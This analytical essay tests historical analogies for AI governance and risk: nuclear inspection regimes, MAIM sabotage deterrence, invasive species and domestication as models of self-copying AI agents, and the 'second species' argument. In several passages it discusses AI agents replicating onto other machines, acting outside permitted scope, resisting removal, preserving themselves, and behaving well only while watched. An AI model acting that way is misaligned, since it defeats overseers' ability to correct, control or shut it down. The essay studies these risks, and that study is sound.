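He looks at three families of nuclear agreement: most states' promises not to acquire the weapons, the limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and the bans on testing. In each family, the strongest widely used inspection system has no known major failure, and it detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Weaker systems did worse. The IAEA's older agreements focused on sites that states declared, and inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq's were in buildings next to ones the inspectors visited.

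After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme under the protocol, and inspectors found traces of processed uranium at three undeclared sites there. The record is good, but the protocol has rarely been tested. In its report on 2021, the agency had still not finished checking for secret activities in 60 of the 132 states with the protocol.

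Nuclear accounting isn't exact either. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kg of plutonium from spent fuel in a year, so a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors make up for this with cameras, seals and repeated visits. An AI inspectorate that lost track of a few chips in a thousand would have a similar accounting problem.

Baker starts his argument about AI with the objections that states raised in nuclear negotiations. He identifies those that seem likely to recur and asks what would reduce each to a problem that some successful nuclear system has already overcome.

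- **Secrecy.** Owners of data centres will fear spies. The superpowers had the same fear about their missiles, yet they told each other where their bases were. Under the New START treaty, inspectors counted warheads through a soft cover that hid their design. For AI, engineers would have to develop something similar, such as a tamper-evident log on the chip that lets an inspector check a rule without seeing the model.
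- **Cost.** Baker's rough calculations put the cost of inspecting large data centres at or below what states accept for nuclear inspections. The chip mechanisms would need to be cheap as well.
- **Lack of precedent.** States can begin with a limited scheme and extend it. The IAEA started with research reactors, went on to all the nuclear sites that a state declares, and began to look for undeclared ones only in the 1990s.

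He concludes that verification would be manageable with these preparations, and calls them "tall orders".

Critics doubt that nuclear verification methods have a counterpart in AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Sastry and colleagues think states would probably find foreign monitoring of their computing with present techniques unacceptably intrusive. Baker himself lists checking software and hardware use as a task that nuclear arms control never had.

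Baker answers that the open technical problems mostly concern privacy and efficiency, which his preparations cover. This answer is good for rules about quantities, such as "no training run above this size without notice", but weaker for rules about what a model can do. One of his own examples would require developers to stop training when a model's hacking skills reach a certain level. A log on a chip can prove that a test ran, but the two sides would still have to trust the test.

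Inspectors also need access, and the good record that Baker describes belongs to states that let them do their work. In September 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency had carried out no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June. *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026) reports that he called the missing information about Iran's declared material a serious concern.

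The claim that inspectors will be able to verify a treaty on large training runs is undecided. No determining element is clearly missing, but engineers still have to build a counterpart to the nuclear inspector's measuring equipment, and states still have to accept it.

### Is there a Hiroshima for AI?

At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman repeated his call for "something like an IAEA" and said it should be able to respond quickly as circumstances change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that in September a candidate to lead the United Nations asked for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons.

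One common objection is about governments' motives rather than the technology. Several writers whom Hatz reviews think the bombing of Hiroshima united governments in alarm, and that nothing has done this for AI. Klyman and Piliero likewise describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths.

Alarm was evidently not enough to bring about international control. The United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, and the Baruch Plan for international control failed soon afterwards. The IAEA opened in 1957, and most states agreed to full inspections only after the treaty of 1968. The greatest improvement in inspections followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, which alarmed governments without killing anyone. An AI agency might therefore begin after a near miss, although one history cannot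 show that a catastrophe was unnecessary.

Governments were worried by late 2026. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) covers the UN meetings in September. On 24 November, the UN's chief urged countries to set up safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The commitments governments have signed are much weaker than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Eighty-eight countries adopted the Delhi Declaration in February, and Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reports that twelve of them, including the United States, joined only after the drafters added that its guidelines were voluntary.

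Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, sees the main gap as a lack of international inspectors. The IAEA's staff work inside nuclear plants, but no international body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. British and American government institutes already test leading models by agreement with the companies, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI agency like the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, as he told Lenta.ru in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). This is a strong objection to an agency that would have to track every model, but a much weaker one to an agency that counts large clusters of chips.

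### Mutual vulnerability

The second conclusion comes from deterrence. By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, which is known as mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI version, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already exists, because any state that tries to gain a lasting monopoly on power must expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

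They describe the sabotage as a ladder. The lowest rung is spying on the developers' messages. The next is covert interference, in which hackers spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, or extorted insiders tamper with its data or weights. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply come after that, followed by missile strikes and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

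The conclusion to be tested is "Because rivals can sabotage each other's AI projects, none of them will make a bid for dominance through AI."

MAIM needs the predicate "neither side tried to get ahead", which is at best disputed for the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence gets the credit for the fact that neither superpower attacked the other, but both went on building weapons, and the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Hendrycks and colleagues say that mutual destruction restrained the arms race, and they cite the 1972 treaty in which both sides gave up most defences against missiles. The treaty did restrain both sides, but it limited missile defences rather than offensive weapons, and the United States left it in 2002.

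Attacks on unfinished weapons programmes would be a closer analogue, but the historical evidence is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union and that American officials considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries acquired nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges, and Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria. Neither Iran nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do.

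### Retaliation after the race is over

Mutual assured destruction depended on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Submarines and dispersed missiles gave each side weapons that the other could not be sure of destroying, so neither side could expect to avoid retaliation by striking first.

Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with superintelligence might locate every submarine or build a working missile defence, and could then impose its will because rivals that had waited could no longer retaliate. They also say that MAIM adds to mutual assured destruction rather than replacing it, so nuclear arsenals remain in the background. But the bid is dangerous precisely because it might make those arsenals useless.

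The ease of copying a model further weakens the threat of sabotage. A bomb or a hacker can ruin a training run, but once the run is finished, its owner can store the weights in a dozen places. Unlike the threat of nuclear retaliation, the threat of sabotage therefore lasts only until training ends, and a state that can hide its project until then escapes it.

The penalty is also smaller. Suppose that a government would gain *G* from a successful bid, would lose *L* if its rivals stopped it, and thinks they would stop it with probability *p*. If it simply weighs expected gains against expected losses, it holds back when

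*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which is the same as *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed the gains from any victory. If the loss *L* is a hundred times the gain *G*, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the government. If the government stands to lose only a data centre and a year's work, *L* might be a tenth of *G*, and it would hold back only if it thought its rivals were more than 91% likely to succeed.

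Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that success is likely, because sabotage is easy. A single unknown flaw in a phone or a messaging program may be enough to spy on most companies, and nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. States can also raise *L* by threatening other targets. Both answers are partly convincing, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power over a training run is hard to believe, for the same reason that nobody bombed China in 1964.

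### Attribution and visible thresholds

Radar and satellites would have shown each superpower where a missile attack came from, but MAIM's cheaper forms of sabotage depend on staying hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. This also means that a developer can't tell an attack from a bug, and might blame a rival for its own mistake.

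Hidden sabotage can still discourage a project's owner if they expect the project to fail, even if they don't know who is responsible. But not knowing weakens the threat of punishment and adds a risk of accidental conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the powers to agree in advance on what each rung of the escalation ladder means.

Deterrence also requires a line that both sides can see. A nuclear explosion is hard to miss, and the international network of sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The closest equivalent in *Superintelligence Strategy* is the start of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no humans involved. Developers already hand part of their research to AI, and that share can rise gradually without any change visible to satellites. Rivals who draw the line early will threaten ordinary commercial work,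 but if they draw it late they may miss the start of the recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI programs that report only whether a site complies, so that states don't have to guess.

Other writers have criticized the proposal on these points. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but predicts that it would slow AI down rather than stop it, and warns of military escalation. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites other critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. It also cites *Refining MAIM*, in which David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets out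 changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

| Determining element | Proposed counterpart | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side can retaliate after the other has struck. | Each side can sabotage the other's AI project. | Sabotage works only before the bid succeeds, and copied weights survive it. | Fail |
| Each side knows who attacked. | Each developer knows who sabotaged it. | The cheapest methods depend on concealment. | Undecided |
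| Both can see the act that brings retaliation. | Both can see when a bid for dominance begins. | Automated research can grow gradually and out of sight. | Undecided, and a fail without inspections |
| Neither can protect itself. | Neither can protect its data centres. | Building underground takes three to five times as long, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but defences against hackers could improve. | Pass for now |

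The argument fails at its first row, so better evidence on the other rows would not save it. Large data centres may be as exposed as cities were in the Cold War, but the AI case has no equivalent of the missile submarine, which could survive a first strike and retaliate. The chip argument does not depend on such an equivalent, so its absence does not weaken that argument.

A weaker conclusion, that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to slow down and accept inspections, does not depend on a defeated state being able to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues also draw this conclusion. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope states will let inspectors into their data centres to avoid sabotage. Baker's preparations have not yet established whether inspectors could tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary training run.

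## Worked test: from introduced species to advanced AI

People draw two arguments about AI from introduced species. One is that a species that reproduces without human help and has escaped its natural enemies will spread until nobody can remove it. The other is that a more capable species displaces a less capable one. Rabbits in Australia are a good analogue only for the first argument because they, like grey squirrels, did not spread through superior intelligence.

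Writers often treat the two arguments as one. Miller's catalogue, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, lists rabbits, tree snakes and rats under the same risk as Cortés and Napoleon. An appendix to Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) likens dangerous AI agents to "an invasive species" and a few lines later warns of humans becoming "a second-class species". But different evidence counts against each argument. If AI systems proved unable to keep copies of themselves running, the first argument would fail but the second would not, since a single system that never copied itself might still outwit people.

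Neither argument supports the prediction that AI will displace humans. The first may support the weaker warning that people could fail to remove a population of self-copying agents, but the test does not settle whether it does.

### The stages of an invasion

Biologists divide an invasion into stages. People transport a species beyond its native range, some individuals get into the wild, they establish a self-sustaining population, and the population spreads. Only a species that reaches the last stage counts as invasive.

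Most species drop out on the way. Under the "tens rule", about 10% get through each step, so if people transport 10,000 species,

10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 get into the wild,
1,000 × 0.1 = 100 establish themselves, and
100 × 0.1 = 10 become invasive.

That is one in a thousand of the species transported, but one in ten of those established, so "ten per cent" is ambiguous unless the starting group is specified. The ecologist Mark Williamson, who helped formulate the rule, allowed a range of 5 to 20% for each step. Over three steps, the low end gives one species in 8,000 and the high end one in 125.

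The rule has done badly in tests. In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) collected 74 published tests of single steps. They counted a test as support for the rule if 5 to 20% of species got through the step, and as evidence against it if more than 25% did. Only 28% of the tests supported the rule, which fit plants and invertebrates better than vertebrates. If a quarter of species got through each of the last two steps, one in 16 of those in the wild would become invasive, rather than the one in 100 the rule predicts.

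A more recent study of plants supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a notice from the American climate research centre NE CASC, reports that two of the centre's researchers, Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley, found ecosystems around the world more vulnerable to plant invasions than the rule implies. The original rule was based on small samples of species in a few places in Britain and Australia.

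### Why the rabbits spread

European settlers brought domestic rabbits to Australia from 1788 onwards. They spread a little in some places, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a review of the virus that Australians later used against rabbits. The invasion of the continent began with a small group of wild rabbits brought from Britain in 1859. *Rooting Out Invasive Species* says an immigrant released them on his land so he could hunt them, as he had done in England. The winters were mild enough for the rabbits to breed all year, and within a decade there were millions. They ate native plants that had evolved to grow slowly in a dry climate.

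The domestic rabbits are a useful near case, since they belonged to the same species and lived on the same continent. The 1859 release was small, so its size can't easily explain the different outcome. The obvious explanation is that the rabbits released in 1859 came from wild stock, although seventy years of farming had probably changed the land too.

In general, the number of founders matters a great deal. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies and found that larger founding groups were more likely to establish themselves. In the 11 experimental studies that supplied raw data, ten times as many founders had about 11 times the odds of success. If ten animals have a 20% chance (odds of 0.25), a hundred have about a 74% chance (odds of about 2.8). Most of the increase in success occurs between 10 and 100 founders.

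Repeated releases also help a species establish itself. Hunters released foxes near Geelong, in Victoria, Australia, at least five times between 1845 and 1873. *The genetic signature left by the range expansion of red foxes* dates their establishment to between 1874 and 1878, and Australia now has more than 7 million. Someone who looked only at the first few releases would have concluded that foxes could not live there.

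Escape from enemies is a popular explanation for invasions, and Jeschke and colleagues found that 54% of 106 tests supported it. For the rabbits, the best evidence is a later attempt to control them. After December 1950, myxoma virus spread across south-eastern Australia and killed enormous numbers of rabbits, so the lack of an effective enemy had evidently been part of the problem. But the virus came from South American rabbits, so it was a new enemy rather than one they had escaped.

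Other explanations that link the invader to its new surroundings did even better. Tests supported the idea that earlier invaders ease the way for later ones 77% of the time, and the idea that invaders carry a weapon new to the natives 74% of the time. Explanations that considered only the invader or only the place were all supported by less than 30% of tests. Support for all six fell as more studies came in, but the pattern gives reason to be wary of predicting an AI invasion from a model's abilities alone.

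Species losses on islands are well documented, but the general claim that islands are especially vulnerable to invaders is poorly tested. Islands make up 5.3% of the world's land but account for 75% of known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*. Jeschke and colleagues found nine tests of the claim that invaders do better on islands than on continents, and only one supported it. Two-thirds of these tests concerned birds, whereas the worst invaders on islands are cats and rats, so the tests may have missed the species that do the damage.

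### Can people get rid of an invader?

Introduced animals can often be removed from islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* counts 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from 998 islands since 1872. Excluding unfinished attempts and islands that the animals later reinvaded, 1,081 of 1,227 attempts (88%) succeeded. More than half of all attempts targeted rats, mostly with poison.

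Removing an introduced species can take a lot of work, as it did on Marion Island in the southern Indian Ocean. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* reports that people brought cats there in 1949 to hunt mice at a weather station. By 1975 there were over 2,000 cats, killing more than 45,000 birds a year. A virus released in 1977 reduced them to about 600 within five years, and hunters and trappers removed the rest by 1991.

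The high success rate comes mainly from small islands. *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions* reports that 78% of successful rodent eradications took place on islands smaller than 100 hectares (one square kilometre). People also choose islands where they expect to succeed. In Australia, fences failed to stop the rabbits. The first field releases of myxoma virus, in dry country without the mosquitoes that carry it, also failed. When the virus finally spread, the surviving rabbits bred, and later generations were more resistant.

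So "nobody can recall it" is true of Australian rabbits but false of Marion Island's cats. Anyone who uses introduced species to argue that AI will be impossible to remove has to explain why AI would resemble the rabbits.

### What would an AI population live on?

A model's weights are easy to copy, but a copied file does nothing until someone or something runs it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical treatment of self-spreading AI, therefore counts only active systems that can help add more. Copying the weights, renting a computer or moving a program to another machine adds nothing to the population unless it leads to another such system. By this definition, a million downloads of an open model are no more an invasion than a million rabbits in hutches, although they do make an escape more likely.

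Tests of AI systems have examined parts of the process. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests whether models can obtain resources, get hold of model weights, start a copy on another machine and keep it running. The best model at the time completed many of the tasks, but models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Models have improved a great deal since, so they may no longer have these weaknesses. In the 2026 test that Müller and colleagues cite, AI systems broke into other machines and copied themselves onto them.

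These results support the claim that AI systems can reproduce. They provide less evidence about whether a population could last, because researchers choose the machines for such tests and nobody spends months trying to remove the copies. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had permitted, but nobody has reported that any of them founded a lasting population.

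Rabbits found grass wherever they went, but an AI agent needs computers that people build, own, power and repair. An agent could steal access to a computer or earn money to rent one, but the owner can notice the bill and switch the machine off. An agent would be easier to find if it needed a large cluster of advanced chips than if it could run on any of millions of ordinary office computers.

An invader that depends on people can still be hard to remove. House mice live on human food in human buildings, and people have never got rid of them. For decades, computer viruses have survived entirely on machines that people run. But such an invader can't survive without people, so a population of AI agents that destroyed the power companies would soon destroy itself. As long as people do the work that AI depends on, this disanalogy blocks the conclusion that AI will displace humans. If robots and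 AI systems took over that work, the disanalogy would no longer block that conclusion.

Security companies, cloud providers and the police are a rough counterpart to natural enemies. Rabbits left their enemies in Europe, but an escaped agent would arrive among defenders who already hunt hostile programs. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, regards computer viruses as the closest existing thing to feral AI. Some viruses mutate their own code, yet defenders have kept up without a catastrophe. This is good evidence that defenders can keep up with programs that change in limited ways, but weaker evidence that they can keep up with agents able to read their software and work out how to evade it.

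Imperfect removal can also make the problem worse. Müller and colleagues compare it to antibiotic treatment, which kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts this and expects a long contest that neither side wins permanently. The rabbits' growing resistance to myxoma virus supports both views, because the virus became less effective but the rabbits never became as free of disease as they were before it arrived.

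Even a complete removal might not last, because anyone who has kept a published model's weights on a disk can start the population again, much as buried seeds can restore a weed after a farmer has cleared the field. This is harder to prevent than the return of rats to an island, because inspectors can check every boat but not every disk that might hold the weights.

### Domestication as a rival analogue

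Barnett's golden retriever is one of many cases in which people took control of another species' reproduction. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, think AI is more like these domesticated species than like wild animals. They use a common biological criterion that a population is domesticated if humans decide which individuals reproduce, and goes feral if it regains that control. GPT-4's developers decided what to build next, so GPT-5 did not come from models competing in the wild.

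Domestication changes which traits help an animal reproduce. A wild animal that fights for food may leave more offspring, but breeders often kill a dog that attacks people or prevent it from breeding. AI companies likewise have reasons to retrain or withdraw a model that disobeys its users. Boudry and Friederich add that something domesticated can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

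The argument from domestication needs the same test as the argument it opposes. Its conclusion is that people will keep control of AI because they decide which systems survive. Selection kept dogs under human control because breeders controlled mating, could see the traits they cared about and were far cleverer than the dogs.

Closed models are a good counterpart to controlled reproduction because they stay on their developers' computers. Müller and colleagues object that anyone can copy and modify an open model, and that hobbyists and criminals select for different things than its developers did. Boudry replies that thousands of breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that medieval farmers produced their crops in the same way. He's right that this is not blind evolution, but a single careless or malicious breeder is enough to let agents loose, and Boudry himself thinks somebody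 probably will eventually.

Developers can see how a model behaves, but they understand little of what happens inside it. Müller and colleagues think this limits any test for rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also knew nothing of genetics and kept the animals they liked. This shows that breeding can succeed without an understanding of the mechanism. But breeders could tolerate an occasional bite, and a failure of advanced AI might do much more harm, so the worry about rare failures remains.

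The match is weakest on the gap in intelligence. Breeders selected cows for milk and dogs for many traits, but never for the ability to outthink people. Developers do select AI systems for intelligence, which in the words of Müller and colleagues means "closing the very gap that enables human control". A system that understood the selection process might also behave well only while its developers were watching. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. Their reply works against the claim that natural selection alone will make AI selfish, but it doesn't show that control will last, because a system could acquire a selfish motive in some other way, such as through a flaw in its training.

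The domestication analogy therefore fits today's closed models, but whether it fits advanced AI is undecided. It would help to know when a system has left the breeder's control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds so that regulators can judge whether the whole system around a model has become able to evolve.

A history of domestication might still affect how an animal or an AI behaves after it escapes. A commenter under Boudry's essay on the brooms wrote that AI can be feral but never wild, and that feral dogs still wag their tails. Australia's domestic rabbits, which never spread far, fit that idea. The wild rabbits of 1859 fit it less well, because people had carried the species around Europe, often as half-tame stock that later returned to the wild. Domestication may therefore delay an invasion without preventing it.

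### Animals that people brought in on purpose

Someone might object that AI is not a stowaway. Companies design it to be useful, whereas an invasive species sounds like an accident.

People introduced many harmful species on purpose. Hunters brought the rabbits and foxes to Australia, and the cats were taken to Marion Island to control mice. Paterson's curse, a purple-flowered weed, was imported to Australia from Britain as an ornamental plant. *Genetic evidence for plural introduction pathways of the invasive weed Paterson’s curse* finds that it probably also came in by accident with animal feed or livestock. A species imported on purpose may even be more dangerous than one that arrives by accident, because people look after it, bring in more and release it where it is likely to thrive.

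A better version of the objection is that developers shape AI, whereas the fox hunters did not shape the foxes they introduced. This difference is real, and it is the same one the domestication argument relies on. The examples show only that introducing something for a useful purpose does not protect against harm.

### The result for the spread argument

The full argument from rabbits to the end of human control breaks one-to-one correspondence, because people who make it usually need humans to correspond to both the settlers and the native animals. In Australia, settlers released the rabbits, lost pasture to them and tried to poison them, while native animals lost food and shelter. If humans correspond to the settlers, the analogy suggests that they may introduce something they can't remove and suffer the consequences for generations. If they correspond to the native animals, it suggests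 displacement, but those animals didn't breed the rabbits or build fences to contain them, whereas humans develop AI and can try to control it.

Displacement also requires competition for the same resources. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) notes that alien organisms might settle in an unoccupied niche on Earth and do no damage. AI agents would use chips and electricity rather than the food and land that people need. Their needs would overlap with ours where data centres take power and water, but much less than the needs of rabbits and bilbies, which eat the same plants.

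The table tests the weaker conclusion that people may be unable to remove a population of self-copying agents. Its last row applies only to displacement.

| Determining element | Proposed counterpart | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits bred without help. | Agents start further working agents without help. | Systems have copied themselves in tests, but nobody has shown a population that lasts. | Undecided |
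| Food grew wherever they went. | Agents can get computing power wherever they go. | People own it and can cut it off, but agents might steal or rent it. | Undecided |
| No enemy kept their numbers down. | Defenders can't keep the agents' numbers down. | Defenders contain computer viruses, but have little experience with agents that plan. | Undecided |
| They occupied more land than anyone could clear. | Copies occupy more machines than anyone can clear. | Published weights are on countless disks, while closed weights are on few. | Pass for open models, undecided for closed ones |
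| They ate what native animals needed. | Agents use up what people need. | The needs overlap only in part, and agents depend on people to run the machines. | Fail at present |

The conclusion that AI will displace humans fails, at least while people run the infrastructure. The weaker conclusion is undecided, and three of its four rows depend on questions researchers can study without the rabbit analogy. For example, they could measure how long a group of AI agents survives in a closed network while defenders try to remove it.

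### Why the biological base rate doesn't carry over

According to the tens rule, one introduced species in a thousand becomes invasive. Even if the rule were reliable for plants and animals, nobody could use it to forecast how many AI systems will become invasive without first deciding what corresponds to a species. Suppose developers have released 1,000 models, and people have started a million copies of them. A rate of one in a thousand gives one invasion if each model counts as a species, and a thousand if each copy does.

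Counting differently isn't the only problem. If 1,000 models were independent, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one invasion would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

But models are not independent. Developers train them in similar ways on similar data, and attackers who find a flaw in one can often use it against others. If all 1,000 models succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 0.1%. Biologists, by contrast, have records of many species that arrived separately and had different outcomes.

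The causes of the rate also differ. A small group of animals can die out because a storm kills several of them or because the survivors can't find mates. An AI agent doesn't need a mate, and its owner can start a thousand identical copies in an afternoon, so the critical range of 10 to 100 founders has no clear meaning for AI. *Ecology of AI Agents* argues that collaboration between agents creates its own population threshold. If so, researchers have to find that threshold by studying agents.

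Adaptation works differently too. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful mutations. AI might therefore spread faster than introduced rabbits. But defenders can also use AI to redesign their tools, so this difference doesn't simply raise the rate.

The success rate of eradication doesn't transfer to AI either. The 88% success rate on islands, most of them presumably chosen because the task looked feasible, is weak evidence about a global network where a cleared machine can be reinfected within seconds. There is also the general difficulty of choosing a reference class. We can still take from biology a list of stages to watch and a reason to keep releases rare.

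### Gorillas and the second species

The argument from capability has a different analogue, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem. Humans and gorillas had a common ancestor about 10 million years ago, and the gorillas' survival now depends on what humans decide. Russell asks whether people could keep their autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the general version, which Carlsmith also uses, the "second species argument".

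The past outcome, human dominance over other species, is not in doubt. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals. Boudry and Friederich, who criticise other arguments about AI and evolution, agree that humans dominate through intelligence, especially by thinking and working together.

But human intelligence was only one reason gorillas ended up at humans' mercy. Humans also wanted the forest for timber and farmland, and gorillas had no influence over what humans were like. Equally intelligent humans who had no use for forests, or whom gorillas had bred to be gentle, might have left the gorillas alone.

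Advanced AI will probably be more intelligent than humans, but this is a forecast. People disagree about whether it will have aims of its own. The instrumental convergence argument is that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry thinks people confuse an animal's permanent drives with the narrow targets of a program. He points to chess computers, which have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

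Chess computers are weak evidence about whether advanced AI could escape human control, because a program that can only move pieces has no way to do so. Boudry also describes language models as waiting passively for a question, but a commenter replied that AI agents now pursue goals for about an hour at a time. The correction is fair, but a user still sets those goals, so it remains unclear whether advanced systems will hold on to aims that nobody gave them.

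People's influence over AI is a clearer disanalogy. Gorillas never trained humans or decided which ones to keep, but developers do both with AI. If this influence lasted, it would prevent AI from taking control, but whether it would last is the same question that the domestication argument left undecided. The prediction that a more intelligent AI will take control therefore fails because it is stronger than the analogy supports, while the warning that it might take control remains undecided.

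A more capable arrival doesn't always win, either. The ecology paper *Over-invasion by functionally equivalent invasive species*, whose abstract appears in *SemCSE-Multi* (2025), a study of software for sorting research papers, models an invader meeting another that is already established. A normally weaker species can sometimes keep out a stronger one because it got there first, and studies of three kinds of rat on islands support the model. Humans also have the advantage of being there first, with armies, laws and power stations. But stronger rats can still win if enough of them arrive, and the rats studied were similar animals that lived in similar ways, so the result may not hold for a much larger difference in ability.

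Boudry's reassurance has an exception of this kind. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that predators rarely kill all their prey. But he notes in passing that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, and attributes this to a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and "several large and dumb animals". He thinks feral AI would be different because it would have to compete with domesticated AI that sides with humans. This argument holds only if the domesticated systems still side with humans once they too are more intelligent than the people who bred them.

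## Where judgements of relevance leave the result open

Two careful people can apply the same test to the same facts and reach opposite results. They may disagree about which elements caused the past outcome, or describe the same element at different levels of detail. They may also have different expectations of future AI, or start from different past cases.

### One list, two verdicts

Suppose that a country began to license a new explosive in 1950 and that for thirty years criminals hardly ever got hold of any. A minister now wants to license a powerful AI model in the same way. She argues from the explosive that criminals will hardly ever get hold of the model either. The case is invented, and so are its six elements:

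| Element | Explosive | AI model | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Makers | Two factories made it. | Two companies make it. | Yes |
| 2. Licences | The law required every buyer to have one. | The bill requires every user to have one. | Yes |
| 3. Inspections | Inspectors visited every buyer. | The regulator has enough staff to visit every user. | Yes |
| 4. Penalties | Illegal sellers went to prison for ten years. | The bill sets the same sentence. | Yes |
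| 5. Copying | Nobody could make more of it from a sample. | Anyone who has the file can copy it. | No |
| 6. Demand | Criminals were content with dynamite. | Nobody knows whether criminals will be content with older models. | Unknown |

Clara and David agree on every entry. Clara thinks the outcome required only elements 1 to 3. She leaves out copying because so little of the explosive ever left licensed hands that it didn't matter what a thief could have done with it. All three of her elements have counterparts, so she records a pass.

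David accepts her three elements but thinks they would not have been enough. A stolen crate could be used for only one robbery, so few people tried to steal one and the inspectors could keep up. He adds element 5, which the AI model lacks, so he records a fail.

The records don't show who is right. The explosive was both licensed and impossible to copy in all thirty years, so Clara and David can't look up a year in which only one of these was true.

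Each of the six elements is either relevant or not, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible selections. One of them is empty and gives no argument to test. If "relevant" means that the outcome required the element, the other 63 divide as follows:

- **Fail:** every selection that includes copying, which makes 2⁵ = 32.
- **Undecided:** every selection that includes demand but not copying, which makes 2⁴ = 16.
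- **Pass:** every selection drawn only from the first four elements, which makes 2⁴ − 1 = 15.

Some selections are much more plausible than others, and the count depends on how the list is written, so this result doesn't mean a 51% chance of failure. If a critic splits copying into "nobody could make more of it" and "nobody could send it abroad in a second", the list has seven elements and 96 of 127 selections fail, although the cases haven't changed.

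The count shows which disagreements matter. Clara and David could disagree about whether the prison sentences made a difference without changing either verdict, because the sentences have a counterpart. But if they agreed that copying was relevant, every selection would fail, and if they agreed that it was irrelevant, none would. Two testers who disagree should therefore start with the elements that have no counterpart, then move to the unknown ones, and leave the rest alone.

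### What caused something that happened only once?

Real histories have the same gap as the history of the explosive. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and people attribute this to fear of retaliation, moral revulsion or luck. In 1999, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a taboo against nuclear weapons had restrained American leaders. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang, 2026) reports a complaint from two methodologists that Tannenwald's account of how the taboo worked is too brief. The account mentions constraints such as leaders' moral convictions and public opinion, but doesn't explain how these shaped the decisions.

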